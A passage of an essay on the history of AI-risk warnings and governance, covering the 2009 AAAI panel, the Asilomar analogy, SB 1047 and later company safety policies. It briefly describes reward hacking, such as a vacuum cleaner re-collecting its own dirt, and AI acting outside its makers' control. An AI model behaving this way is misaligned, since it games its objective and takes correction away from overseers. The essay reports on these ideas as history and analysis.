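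Members also pointed out that no existing project looked likely to produce a system that could improve itself. The New Yorker listed further doubts about the intelligence explosion. Nobody fully understood what intelligence was or whether it had an upper limit. A machine might have to acquire knowledge slowly, through experience, however well designed its software was. And a program that rewrote itself might break. These are real difficulties for Good's argument, which assumes that design skill is enough. But most of them are open questions, so they are a better reason for uncertainty than for reassuring the public.

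McAllester, who chaired the subgroup that dealt with the intelligence explosion, made this point to the magazine. He was uncomfortable saying "we are ninety-nine per cent certain that we are safe for fifty years", because that felt like hubris. Even 99 per cent certainty would leave a 1 per cent risk. If the disaster killed everyone, that would be an expected loss of 68 million of the 6.8 billion people alive in 2009. He was not among the six speakers listed for the public session in Pasadena, though the chairs of the other two subgroups were.

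The panel's judgement is hard to check because the chairs published so little evidence for it. They gave no probabilities, didn't say how many members were sceptical, and didn't answer Good's or Vinge's arguments step by step. They proposed sharing the reasons for scientists' comfort with the public, but the interim report gives hardly any beyond the slow pace of progress. They also treated their two main worries differently, wanting defences against criminal AI before there was any evidence of it but proposing both research and reassurance on loss of control. They could have defended this by arguing that the smartphone virus, unlike a superintelligence, was a short step from existing software.

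The panel's membership was also narrow. It did not include Joy, Kurzweil, Vinge, Bostrom or Yudkowsky, so nobody who had made the arguments was there to defend them. It also left out Russell, whose textbook had discussed human extinction, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known advocates of neural networks, which were about to transform the field. The members were well qualified to judge the AI of 2009, but they had an interest in the answer, since public alarm could cost them funding or bring restrictions. The Singularity Institute had the opposite interest, but having an interest did not make either group wrong.

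Meeting in person affected at least one sceptic. Mitchell told The New York Times that he had arrived thinking Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions, but left wanting to be more outspoken, particularly about the vast amounts of data that companies and others collect about people's lives. That concern was real, but Joy had been warning about something else.

Itamar Arel, a machine learning researcher, wrote a critical comment for the 2012 reprint. He thought the chairs' report reflected the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough, and warned that one might come fairly soon. He wrote that dismissing the more extreme scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". He suggested looking to neuroscience for a breakthrough, and named "deep machine learning", which uses layered networks, as a promising example. The Toronto network that started the boom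 in deep learning also appeared in 2012.

Vinge, commenting in the same book, was surprisingly friendly. He agreed with the panel that better cooperation between people and computers mattered, and thought it was the most important way to ensure a good outcome. He saw no need for anyone to "cry in the wilderness", because more and more people would join the work, mostly for happy reasons. That is probably true of building AI, but people who join for happy reasons will not necessarily work on its dangers.

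### What other researchers thought

The panel's doubts seem to have been typical of the field, though the best available poll is a poor one. In July 2006, Dartmouth College held AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the summer project that gave AI its name. Organizers asked participants when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, 41 per cent said it would take more than fifty years and 41 per cent said never. The remaining 18 per cent chose answers within fifty years.

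Nobody knows how many people answered, and many of them were probably students. The question was also ambiguous, since someone who thought a computer could do any human job but never be conscious might reasonably have answered "never". This may explain why 41 per cent of participants called human-level intelligence impossible, while the AAAI panel unanimously called it possible in principle three years later.

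The founders of the field who spoke at the conference were also divided. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely by 2056 but not certain. Oliver Selfridge, another veteran of the 1956 project, did not expect it by then, while Ray Solomonoff thought really smart machines were not far off and that the danger would be political. The poll and the speeches are good evidence that most AI researchers did not expect human-level machines soon, but not evidence about whether such machines would be safe, since the poll had no question about safety.

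### How opinion changed

*Intelligence Explosion*, Selman's slides from about five years after the panel, reports that members thought the subject needed careful study but saw "no high urgency for immediate action". They found the warnings, which had come from outside AI, too alarmist. Selman was blunter in The New Yorker, saying the attitude had been that the subject was interesting but academic, because it was not going to happen.

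By the time of the slides, Selman thought a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. His main explanation was that machines were starting to see and hear after more than fifty years of research. Researchers had built many planning and reasoning techniques on the assumption that something else would tell the program what was around it. For example, a robot might be able to plan how to fetch a cup from the kitchen, but only if somebody told it where the cup was. Selman said even Thrun's prizewinning car had driven around "blind". Once perception worked, researchers could connect it to the older techniques and get much more out of them.

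Selman also saw the success of neural networks as support for Moravec's view that hardware had been holding the field back. The central ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He admitted that the field had not predicted this, and that many researchers had abandoned neural networks. The panel's best argument had been the field's disappointing record, which was out of date within five years.

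Selman still saw unsolved problems, including common sense. He illustrated this one with a sentence he credited to Oren Etzioni, another panelist: "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." A person knows at once that the table was made of Styrofoam, but a program of the time had no good way to tell, though modern chatbots usually can.

He found no agreement on what to do about more powerful AI. In 2009 he had said AI differed from genetics because it was not urgent. Now he said that the biologists' experiments had posed immediate risks that they could contain physically, whereas AI's basic techniques have too many ordinary uses to be contained that way. He thought researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technology, such as face recognition, would be much harder. He preferred building safeguards into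 AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate programs to watch over them. He called one version "Friendly AI by design" and credited it to Russell, so Yudkowsky's term "Friendly AI" had reached the people who had once found such warnings over-hyped.

The difference was already visible at the field's international conference in August 2013, where Russell chaired a panel on what would happen if AI succeeded. Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, recalled the discussion as intense but cordial. She spoke on the panel, as did Thrun and a former president of AAAI. This time the organizers had also invited someone from outside the field who worked on extinction risk, Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded at Oxford.

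### A century of reports and a list of research

Horvitz concluded that the panel's questions were too large for one study. In early 2014 he proposed a hundred-year programme to Stanford University, which accepted it that June. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) sets out the plan, in which a standing committee recruits a new panel every five years and each panel spends about a year assessing how AI is developing and affecting people.

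Horvitz suggested eighteen topics, including privacy, warfare, criminal AI, the economy and loss of control. On loss of control, he wanted research on whether a dangerous superintelligence could arise, how it might do so, and what people could do to make it less likely. He also wrote that delays in using beneficial AI in fields such as medicine would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had raised, and he worried that premature fear of losing control might slow or stop valuable research. He took the danger seriously enough to include it in a study planned to last a century, but he was still partly trying to reassure people.

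The study, now known as AI100, is still running, and Sheila McIlraith, a member of the 2009 panel, chairs its standing committee. Its first report, in 2016, found no reason to think AI was an imminent threat to humanity. The second, in 2021, described a turning point at which people had to pay attention to everyday uses and abuses of AI, according to Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI’s promises and perils*. The third was due in 2026. A report every five years suits a technology that changes more slowly than AI. ChatGPT came out a little over a year after the second report, and chatbot companies had released several generations of their products before the third was ready.

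The list of research priorities that came out of a conference in January 2015 was a clearer break with the panel's view. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, presented it as a natural continuation of the AAAI panel's work, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting it. The computer science in it covers four problems:

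- Verification means proving that a system meets its specification.
- Validity means making sure that a system that meets its specification does not also do something unwanted. A robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible might empty its bin on the floor and collect the same dirt again.
- Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping people able to correct a system after it has started running.

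The vacuum cleaner has the problem that Wiener described in 1960. Russell and colleagues admitted that verification cannot solve it, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the specification against. They also saw special difficulties in verifying a system that repeatedly modifies itself, because a powerful formal system cannot straightforwardly prove that a similar one is trustworthy.

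They argued that a modest investment in research is worthwhile as long as the chance of building superintelligence isn't negligible, just as a homeowner buys insurance without expecting a fire. They noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. This example shows that an eminent scientist can be badly wrong about his own field, though it doesn't show how often that happens.

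Practical recommendations changed less between 2009 and 2015 than attitudes toward long-term risk, since the 2009 panel had already asked for research on verification. The panel's advice came with a plan to tell the public not to worry, whereas thousands of people signed a 2015 letter that treated the long-term risk as a reason to do the research. Neither document called for limits on building AI. Russell and colleagues raised policy mainly as a subject for study, and asked how to judge whether a policy was enforceable or would stifle useful technology.

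### The panelists who stayed sceptical

Etzioni, who went on to run the Allen Institute for AI, was not persuaded. In 2016 he published a survey of 80 AAAI fellows, with a headline to the effect that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He had asked the fellows when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5 per cent chose "more than 25 years" while 25 per cent chose "never". Etzioni counted both groups as unworried because he regarded anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

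In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell objected that the survey had not asked about a threat. They revealed that Russell was worried, even though he was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years". They preferred a survey by Bostrom of the hundred most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. However, only 29 of the hundred replied, and people who worry about a subject may be more likely to answer questions about it.

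Dafoe and Russell were right about the main point, because a date is not a measure of danger. Nuclear controls took about 25 years to build, so it isn't obviously too early to start work. Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he did not concede the argument. At a later technology summit, he warned that people who extrapolate exponential trends can be "exponentially wrong", according to Mind Matters' *Is Ray Kurzweil’s Singularity Now Nearer — or Impossible?*

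Andrew Ng had been at Asilomar and almost certainly knew about the progress that impressed Selman. He had helped start Google's neural network project, which in 2012 trained a network that learned to recognize cats from unlabelled video images. Yet in 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison is fair if AI will become dangerous gradually, because crowding on Mars would be foreseeable for decades and people could stop sending settlers. It doesn't fit a hard takeoff, which would give much less warning.

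## Why were the proposals not adopted as AI advanced?

The simplest explanation for why nobody adopted the proposals is that superhuman AI seemed too remote to govern, as Ng's remark about Mars suggests. There are at least five rival explanations. The people giving the warnings had little standing in AI research. Their proposals lacked the detail that officials would need to enforce them. Many of the most worried people preferred to build AI themselves. No public body had the expertise to judge the subject. Competition between companies and between countries discouraged restraint.

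These explanations are hard to tell apart for the years before 2010, because most of them were true at the same time. Later events help separate them. By 2023 many eminent researchers were worried, and by 2024 legislators had a detailed bill in front of them. A lack of expert concern or of detailed proposals therefore cannot explain why governments and companies still refused to act or broke their promises.

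### Did the danger seem too remote?

If the main obstacle was that advanced AI seemed far off, governments should have ignored the warnings while AI was weak and acted on them once it grew powerful. They did ignore them at first. In 2003 a congressional committee spent only a few minutes on superhuman intelligence, and in 2009 the AAAI panel saw no need to hurry.

Waiting can be sensible when a technology is young. David Collingridge argued in *The social control of technology* (1980) that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its development. By the time the effects are obvious, the technology is often too embedded in society and the economy to control easily. He called this the "dilemma of control".

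The lie detector is an example of a technology that spread before anyone had settled whether it worked. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an American judge refused to accept polygraph evidence in a 1922 murder trial, and scientists repeatedly opposed its use in court. Employers adopted it anyway, and by 1983 American job applicants were taking more than a million tests a year outside the federal government. A study for Congress that year found only limited evidence that the tests were valid.

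AI fits the dilemma closely. In 2003 American universities did much of the field's research with government grants, so a few agencies could have attached conditions to the money, but nobody knew which conditions would make superhuman AI safer. Twenty years later people had better ideas about what to require, but ChatGPT alone had about 100 million users and companies had spent tens of billions of dollars on the technology.

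Collingridge wanted people to make decisions they could easily reverse if things turned out badly, rather than try harder to forecast. For AI in 2003, this might have meant a register of very large computers, a small staff of inspectors, and some practice in shutting a computer down, none of which required predicting when superintelligence would arrive.

### The case against early rules

Anyone who wrote binding rules in 2003 would probably have written the wrong ones, which is a better argument against early regulation than how far off advanced AI seemed. Joy feared self-copying nanomachines that nobody has yet built. Hibbard would have required AI to pursue a goal that he began revising a year later. The Singularity Institute expected a small team of programmers to design the first superintelligence, so rules based on its ideas might not have covered the companies that trained huge neural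 networks instead.

Mistaken rules can also be hard to repeal, because officials, lawyers and established companies come to depend on them. The encyclopedia article *Collingridge dilemma* quotes the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who complains that discussions of the dilemma implicitly recommend "preemptive control" of young technologies. His criticism is fair to some people who cite the dilemma, but Collingridge also distrusted prediction.

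If ten new technologies look equally alarming and only one will prove dangerous, a government that regulates all ten pays for ten sets of rules, nine of them useless. This is worthwhile only if the useful set prevents a loss more than ten times as large as the average cost of a set. Preventing extinction seems easily worth that much, but rules for a technology that nobody understands may not prevent anything.

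Both sides can find support in the history of recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1974 biologists paused some of this research because they feared creating new diseases. Within a few years they had learned from experience that the dangers were minimal, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had signed the call for a pause but soon changed his mind, and he was right about the danger.

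But the pause slowed research only briefly, and the guidelines that followed included an amendment procedure that officials used to relax them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that these controls allowed decades of research without a documented public health incident and without sacrificing scientific progress. This history suggests that early rules need not hinder research much if officials are willing to loosen them. It doesn't prove that the controls prevented any harm, since the work might have been safe without them.

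### Did the messengers lack standing?

Joy had never worked in AI, Yudkowsky had not attended high school, and Hibbard specialized in scientific visualization. If their warnings failed mainly because they lacked standing, the same warnings should have succeeded once leading AI researchers repeated them.

Concern about advanced AI was slow to gain respectability. As late as 2016, *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* drew its conclusions from what its subtitle called a battle over "the legitimacy of the debate". But by then the subject was becoming an academic field. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formal beginnings of both AI safety and AI ethics to the mid-2010s, when organizations were putting AI systems to practical use.

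*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to philosophers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and credits a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning their concerns into a technical agenda. One of the five problems in the 2016 paper was reward hacking, in which a machine scores well without doing what its designers wanted, as when a vacuum cleaner collects the same dirt twice. Researchers could work on this without believing in superintelligence, which made the field much easier to join.

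People worried about advanced AI also became influential. In 2024 Ahmed and colleagues published an ethnography of the AI safety community, based on close observation of its online forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions. They paid particular attention to the community's roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good. According to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found close-knit networks, a shared jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that everyone would come to think alike. They also found that this fairly small group had an outsized influence on policy. Such a group can get politicians to listen without the whole profession's approval.

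The community had more trouble finding allies. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) found that people often define the field as only or mainly about catastrophes from future systems. Many scholars of AI ethics cared more about harms already happening, such as the wrongful arrests of Black men misidentified by facial recognition software. *Studying People to Study AI* cites a study by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who found that relations between the two groups ranged from "radical confrontation" to attempts to build bridges. When thousands of people signed a letter in 2023 asking for a pause in AI development, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of large language models replied that it distracted from real harms, though they wanted regulation too. It is hard to say how many votes were lost because of this division, but it meant that two groups who both wanted rules often campaigned against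 each other.

### What the biologists had

The biologists of the 1970s restricted their own research because of a danger that nobody had yet seen, so their success is a useful test of what AI lacked. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, made the comparison for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the renamed Singularity Institute. Together with Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, her study gives the following sequence:

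1. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, complained to her supervisor, Paul Berg. Mertz gave up the project, and Berg eventually put the experiment on hold.
2. In 1973 Herbert Boyer described a method that made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists who heard him voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the Academy put Berg in charge.
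3. In July 1974 Berg's committee asked scientists everywhere to pause certain experiments. Everyone complied.
4. In February 1975 an international meeting at Asilomar agreed that most of the work could resume under safety guidelines, while the most dangerous experiments should wait.
5. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, issued official guidelines based on these recommendations. Scientists had to follow them to receive its money.

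The biologists were respected in their field. Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new method together, signed Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' 1974 letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Three of the five organizers of the Asilomar meeting won Nobel prizes, although only one had done so by the end of 1975. No comparable group of AI researchers called for precautions in the 2000s.

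The biologists who called for the pause worked out detailed rules only afterwards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched four levels of risk with four levels of containment. At the lowest level, scientists had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind airlocks, showered on the way out, and used bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The statement also listed experiments to defer, including any that cloned toxin genes or used more than 10 litres of culture to make a harmful product.

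So a vague first proposal doesn't have to fail. The biologists could fill in the details within months because hospitals and laboratories already knew how to handle dangerous germs. AI researchers had no such experience with dangerous programs. In 2015 Russell told *Science* that he knew of no large movement for regulation "because we don't know how to write such regulation", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us--Revisited*. Detailed proposals were rare, but Hibbard had made one some twelve years earlier, with a threshold and a plan for enforcing it, and no government took any notice.

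The table compares the biologists' other advantages with the situation in AI.

| What helped the biologists | AI, 2000–2009 | AI since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A particular experiment to stop | None that anyone could name | Training runs larger than any before |
| A call to pause from the people doing the work | None | Many researchers, but few who ran the largest projects |
| A small field | Thousands of researchers, any of whom might have mattered | A handful of companies able to train the largest systems |
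| Known ways to contain an accident | None | Partial and unproven |
| A funder able to enforce rules | Government agencies, which did not try | Private investors, who wanted products |

The lack of such an experiment mattered most in the 2000s. The biologists' fears were also speculative, but they concerned things that someone could do almost immediately with ordinary equipment. Grace found no sign that anyone had foreseen the new technique many years ahead, or that the biologists had acted long before the danger seemed near. This supports the view that AI governance was held back because the danger seemed remote, since the biologists might also have ignored a warning about recombinant DNA in 1955.

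Since 2023, the main gap has been the lack of a public funder. The number of organizations that matter is small again, but their money comes from investors and customers. Berg thought publicly funded scientists should find common cause with the public before commercial interests become involved. AI researchers had that chance in the 2000s, but few saw a reason to take it.

In January 2017 AI researchers met at the same conference centre to try to repeat the biologists' success. The meeting produced 23 principles, one of which asked teams developing AI to cooperate so that nobody cut corners on safety. The heads of DeepMind and OpenAI signed the principles, but no funder made following them a condition of funding, and the two organizations became fierce competitors.

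Historians have also questioned the idea that the biologists governed themselves. In June 1976, the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT. A local review board then met twice a week through the autumn to hear from the scientists, while the city threatened a complete ban if the board could not agree on rules. After demands for regular inspections, Cambridge passed an ordinance in February 1977 that went further than the federal guidelines. Issues in Science and Technology concludes that voluntary moratoria have rarely been enough.

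Commercial interests threatened the rules even then. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Yi notes that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules while racing to clone the insulin gene. However, Grace found that companies generally followed the guidelines more carefully than most universities, even though nobody required them to. *Asilomar Goes Underground* explains that academics around Boston resented local regulation, but firms welcomed it because predictable rules were good for business and reassured investors.

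This is encouraging for anyone who wants to regulate AI companies. But a biotechnology firm with good containment could still make insulin, while an AI company that agrees not to build a more capable system gives up the product itself.

### Did governments lack the competence?

Most legislators in 2003 knew very little about AI, and Congress had closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which might have helped them. Congress had created the office in 1972 to give early indications of the good and bad effects of new technologies, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) explains. The office wrote studies on subjects from defence to health care, had other experts review them, and offered Congress several policy options.

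Republicans, who wanted to cut spending, won control of the House of Representatives in 1994 for the first time in 40 years. The OTA cost $22 million a year, or about eight cents per American. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reports that the House voted to move the OTA's work to the Congressional Research Service with a budget of $15 million. An attempt in the Senate to save the office failed 54 to 45, and negotiators from the two chambers then agreed to abolish it. It closed at the end of September 1995 and all 200 jobs were lost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress’ Own ‘Think Tank’ Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995).

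The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, later took over some of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It produced 18 technology assessments in 17 years, according to Physics Today. A 2015 Common Dreams commentary on Joy's article blamed the OTA's closure for Congress's neglect of such dangers.

The OTA's closure cannot explain much by itself. Britain and Germany kept similar offices for their parliaments, and neither country regulated superhuman AI in the 2000s. Congress asked outside experts about AI in 2003, but the National Research Council's reviewers recommended no standards for it. A good OTA report might have helped legislators see which warnings deserved attention and given officials a list of things to watch for, but it would still have gone to a Congress that saw no urgent reason to act.

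Governments can also build expertise quickly when they want it. The Cambridge board learned enough about recombinant DNA in a few months to recommend rules that the city adopted. In November 2023 Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, which hired technical staff and tested new models. But just over a year later the US government cancelled some of its rules for AI developers, so a lack of experts was not its main problem by then.

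### The worried people who built AI

The Singularity Institute had argued that careful people should build advanced AI before careless people did. If this preference helped to prevent governance, we would expect people worried about AI to have put their effort into AI laboratories and relied on promises of self-governance, as several of the most influential did.

Shane Legg had worked for Goertzel's earlier AI company and written a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines. He founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In a 2011 interview, he named AI as his number one risk for the century, ahead of engineered diseases. Peter Thiel, one of DeepMind's first investors, was also a major donor to the Singularity Institute, which was warning about AI. Legg and Hassabis had met him through the Institute's annual conference.

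DeepMind's founders tried to keep control of what they made. When Google bought the company in 2014, it promised them that an ethics board would oversee their technology. Google never publicly named the board's members. The founders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

Distrust of Google helped create OpenAI. In early 2015 Sam Altman, who ran a company that invested in start-ups, wrote on his blog that governments should regulate the development of superhuman AI. That May he emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email later became an exhibit in a lawsuit between them. In December Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI as a charity, with $1 billion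 in pledges and a promise to serve humanity without needing to make a profit.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another careful project with good values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. The promise was an attempt to keep developers from racing each other, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified.

Building large models was very expensive, so OpenAI, a charity, set up a company in 2019 that could pay investors up to a fixed limit. The charity's board kept legal control of the company, including the power to dismiss its chief executive. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with its members. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, many of them with valuable shares at stake, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor,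 offered them jobs. The board could not enforce its decision without risking the loss of the company. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

A group of OpenAI employees who wanted a more cautious laboratory had already left to start Anthropic in 2021. Each group had reasons to trust itself more than the others, so the effort to have responsible people build AI first produced three leading competitors.

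AI builders did not always oppose regulation, but it was easier to support it in general than to support a particular bill that would take effect soon. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most powerful AI systems. When California's legislature considered a narrower law in 2024, OpenAI opposed it and said that the federal government should set the rules.

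### What happened when concern became widespread?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to one. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Russell, Musk and Yoshua Bengio. Musk also registered a new AI company, xAI, that March. Over the next six months, no leading laboratory announced a pause and no government ordered one.

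The biologists' general pause had lasted about seven months, so the letter did not ask for an unusually long one. But the inventors of the new DNA technique had signed the 1974 letter, whereas the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign this one. In May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers, and Quartz compared him with Berg. Hinton's resignation did not stop any work at Google, though, while Berg had stopped an experiment in his own laboratory.

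Later that month the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did sign a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Legg, Hinton and Bengio signed it too. Their signatures showed that people inside the field were also worried. The statement contained no proposals, which made it easier to sign.

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported it. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, as did Ng and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li.

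Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, though he wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. His main objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, so it could give people false confidence about smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

Newsom had a point. Three months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the leading American ones and had been trained with about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a thirtieth of the bill's threshold. But the bill would have let officials revise the threshold from 2027, and a law that covers only the largest models still covers some dangerous ones. Newsom's objection was therefore a better reason to improve the bill than to have no law.

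The veto is strong evidence against three of the explanations, at least for 2024. Governor Newsom accepted that the danger deserved action, some of the most respected AI researchers supported the bill, and the bill was detailed enough to enforce. Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

National policy became less restrictive a few months later. In October 2023 President Biden had ordered developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order, which his party's platform had said hindered innovation, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The order had mainly required companies to provide information, but even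 this light requirement was vulnerable because a new president could revoke it.

The apparent remoteness of the danger could still explain part of this. Ng and some other opponents of the California bill thought catastrophic AI was science fiction, and many politicians may have privately agreed. But that doesn't explain why people who did believe in the danger also retreated.

### Competition between companies and countries

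Anthropic is the clearest case, because its founders had started it to be careful. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. This implied it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

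On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. An executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It kept its existing protections and promised regular reports on risk, but turned some planned safeguards, including security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry.

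The original promise was weaker than many people thought. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that the company would pause. They disliked the change at first but decided that honesty was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They also noticed that the old policy had given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because doing so might have triggered a pause.

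Companies have an interest in blaming their competitors, so their explanations need checking. If Anthropic's difficulty was that nobody else would stop, it should have campaigned hard for a law that made everybody stop. Williams and Freund thought it did less than its own argument required, though they acknowledged the difficult political climate. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

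The remoteness of the danger explains the inaction before 2010 better than competition does. Few people in the 2000s saw a danger worth restraining. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist for most or all of that time, and no government was racing to build superintelligence. A country could have adopted Hibbard's main threshold in 2003 without giving up any AI product then on sale. Competition better explains the later refusals and reversals. Vinge and de Garis had predicted that rivalry would defeat restraint, and they were largely right about the 2020s.

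A powerful new technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible, although most of the proposals fail, according to several studies reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). The studies cover the years just after the Second World War, when the great powers seriously discussed international control of the atomic bomb. For AI, the most favourable years were perhaps 2015 to 2019, when prominent researchers had taken up the subject, the leading laboratories were signing principles together, and investors had much less money at stake than they would a few years later. No government made a serious attempt at binding controls on advanced AI in those years.

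International rivalry would have been a problem even then. According to one study in the same review, a plan that locks in one country's technological lead will never look fair to its rivals. Restraint by one side can also alert the other. When Western physicists stopped publishing work on nuclear fission during the war, Soviet physicists noticed the gap in the journals, took it as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed their government harder to build one.

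Rivalry sometimes leads governments to restrict AI. In 2026 the Trump administration, which had promised to remove barriers to the industry, briefly imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable. It feared that hostile users could get around their safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Before lifting the restrictions, it allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos.

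## How do the warnings and proposals compare with AI in 2026?

By December 2026 there was enough evidence to judge several of the early claims. The most important forecasts, about machines that surpass people, were for dates still years away.

| Date | Claim | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Moravec: a $1,000 computer will match the brain's computing power by about 2030 | Right and about ten years early, by his own estimate of the brain |
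| 1999 | Moravec: machines will match human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050 | Undecided |
| 1999 | Kurzweil: a $1,000 computer will match the brain around 2020 | Wrong, by his own estimate of the brain |
| 1999 | Kurzweil: machines will pass for human in typed conversation by 2029 | Right for short conversations, undecided for long ones |
| 2003 | Kurzweil: an intelligence will surpass any known human's by 2029 | Undecided |
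| 2000 | Joy: mass destruction will need knowledge but no large facilities | Undecided for using AI, wrong so far for building the most powerful AI |
| 2003 | Hibbard: wealthy institutions will own the most powerful systems | Right so far |
| 2003 | Hibbard: a frightened public will make politicians regulate or prohibit AI | Partly right |
| 2001–2003 | Yudkowsky and Bostrom: AI may act outside its makers' control | Right on a small scale, undecided for a lasting loss of control |

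### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

The Nvidia GeForce RTX 3080, a graphics card that went on sale for $699 in 2020, can perform about 10<sup>14</sup> low-precision operations a second, which was Moravec's estimate for the brain. Kurzweil's estimate was 200 times higher. In 2025 Nvidia's fastest gaming card cost $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1999 money, and even by the most generous count it reached only about a sixth of Kurzweil's figure. Kurzweil had assumed that the doubling time would keep shrinking, but it did not.

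In 2020, a gaming PC had as much computing power as a brain by Moravec's estimate, but it was nowhere near as capable as a person. The systems that impressed people took far more computation to train. Moravec's estimate implies that a brain performs about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations in its first twenty years, whereas the largest training runs of the 2020s took more than 10<sup>26</sup>, over a thousand times as many. Either he underestimated the brain or engineers had found a much less efficient way to produce intelligence. Kurzweil's higher estimate of the brain's computing power reduces the gap to about eightfold, so it may be closer to the truth, even though it made his hardware forecast wrong.

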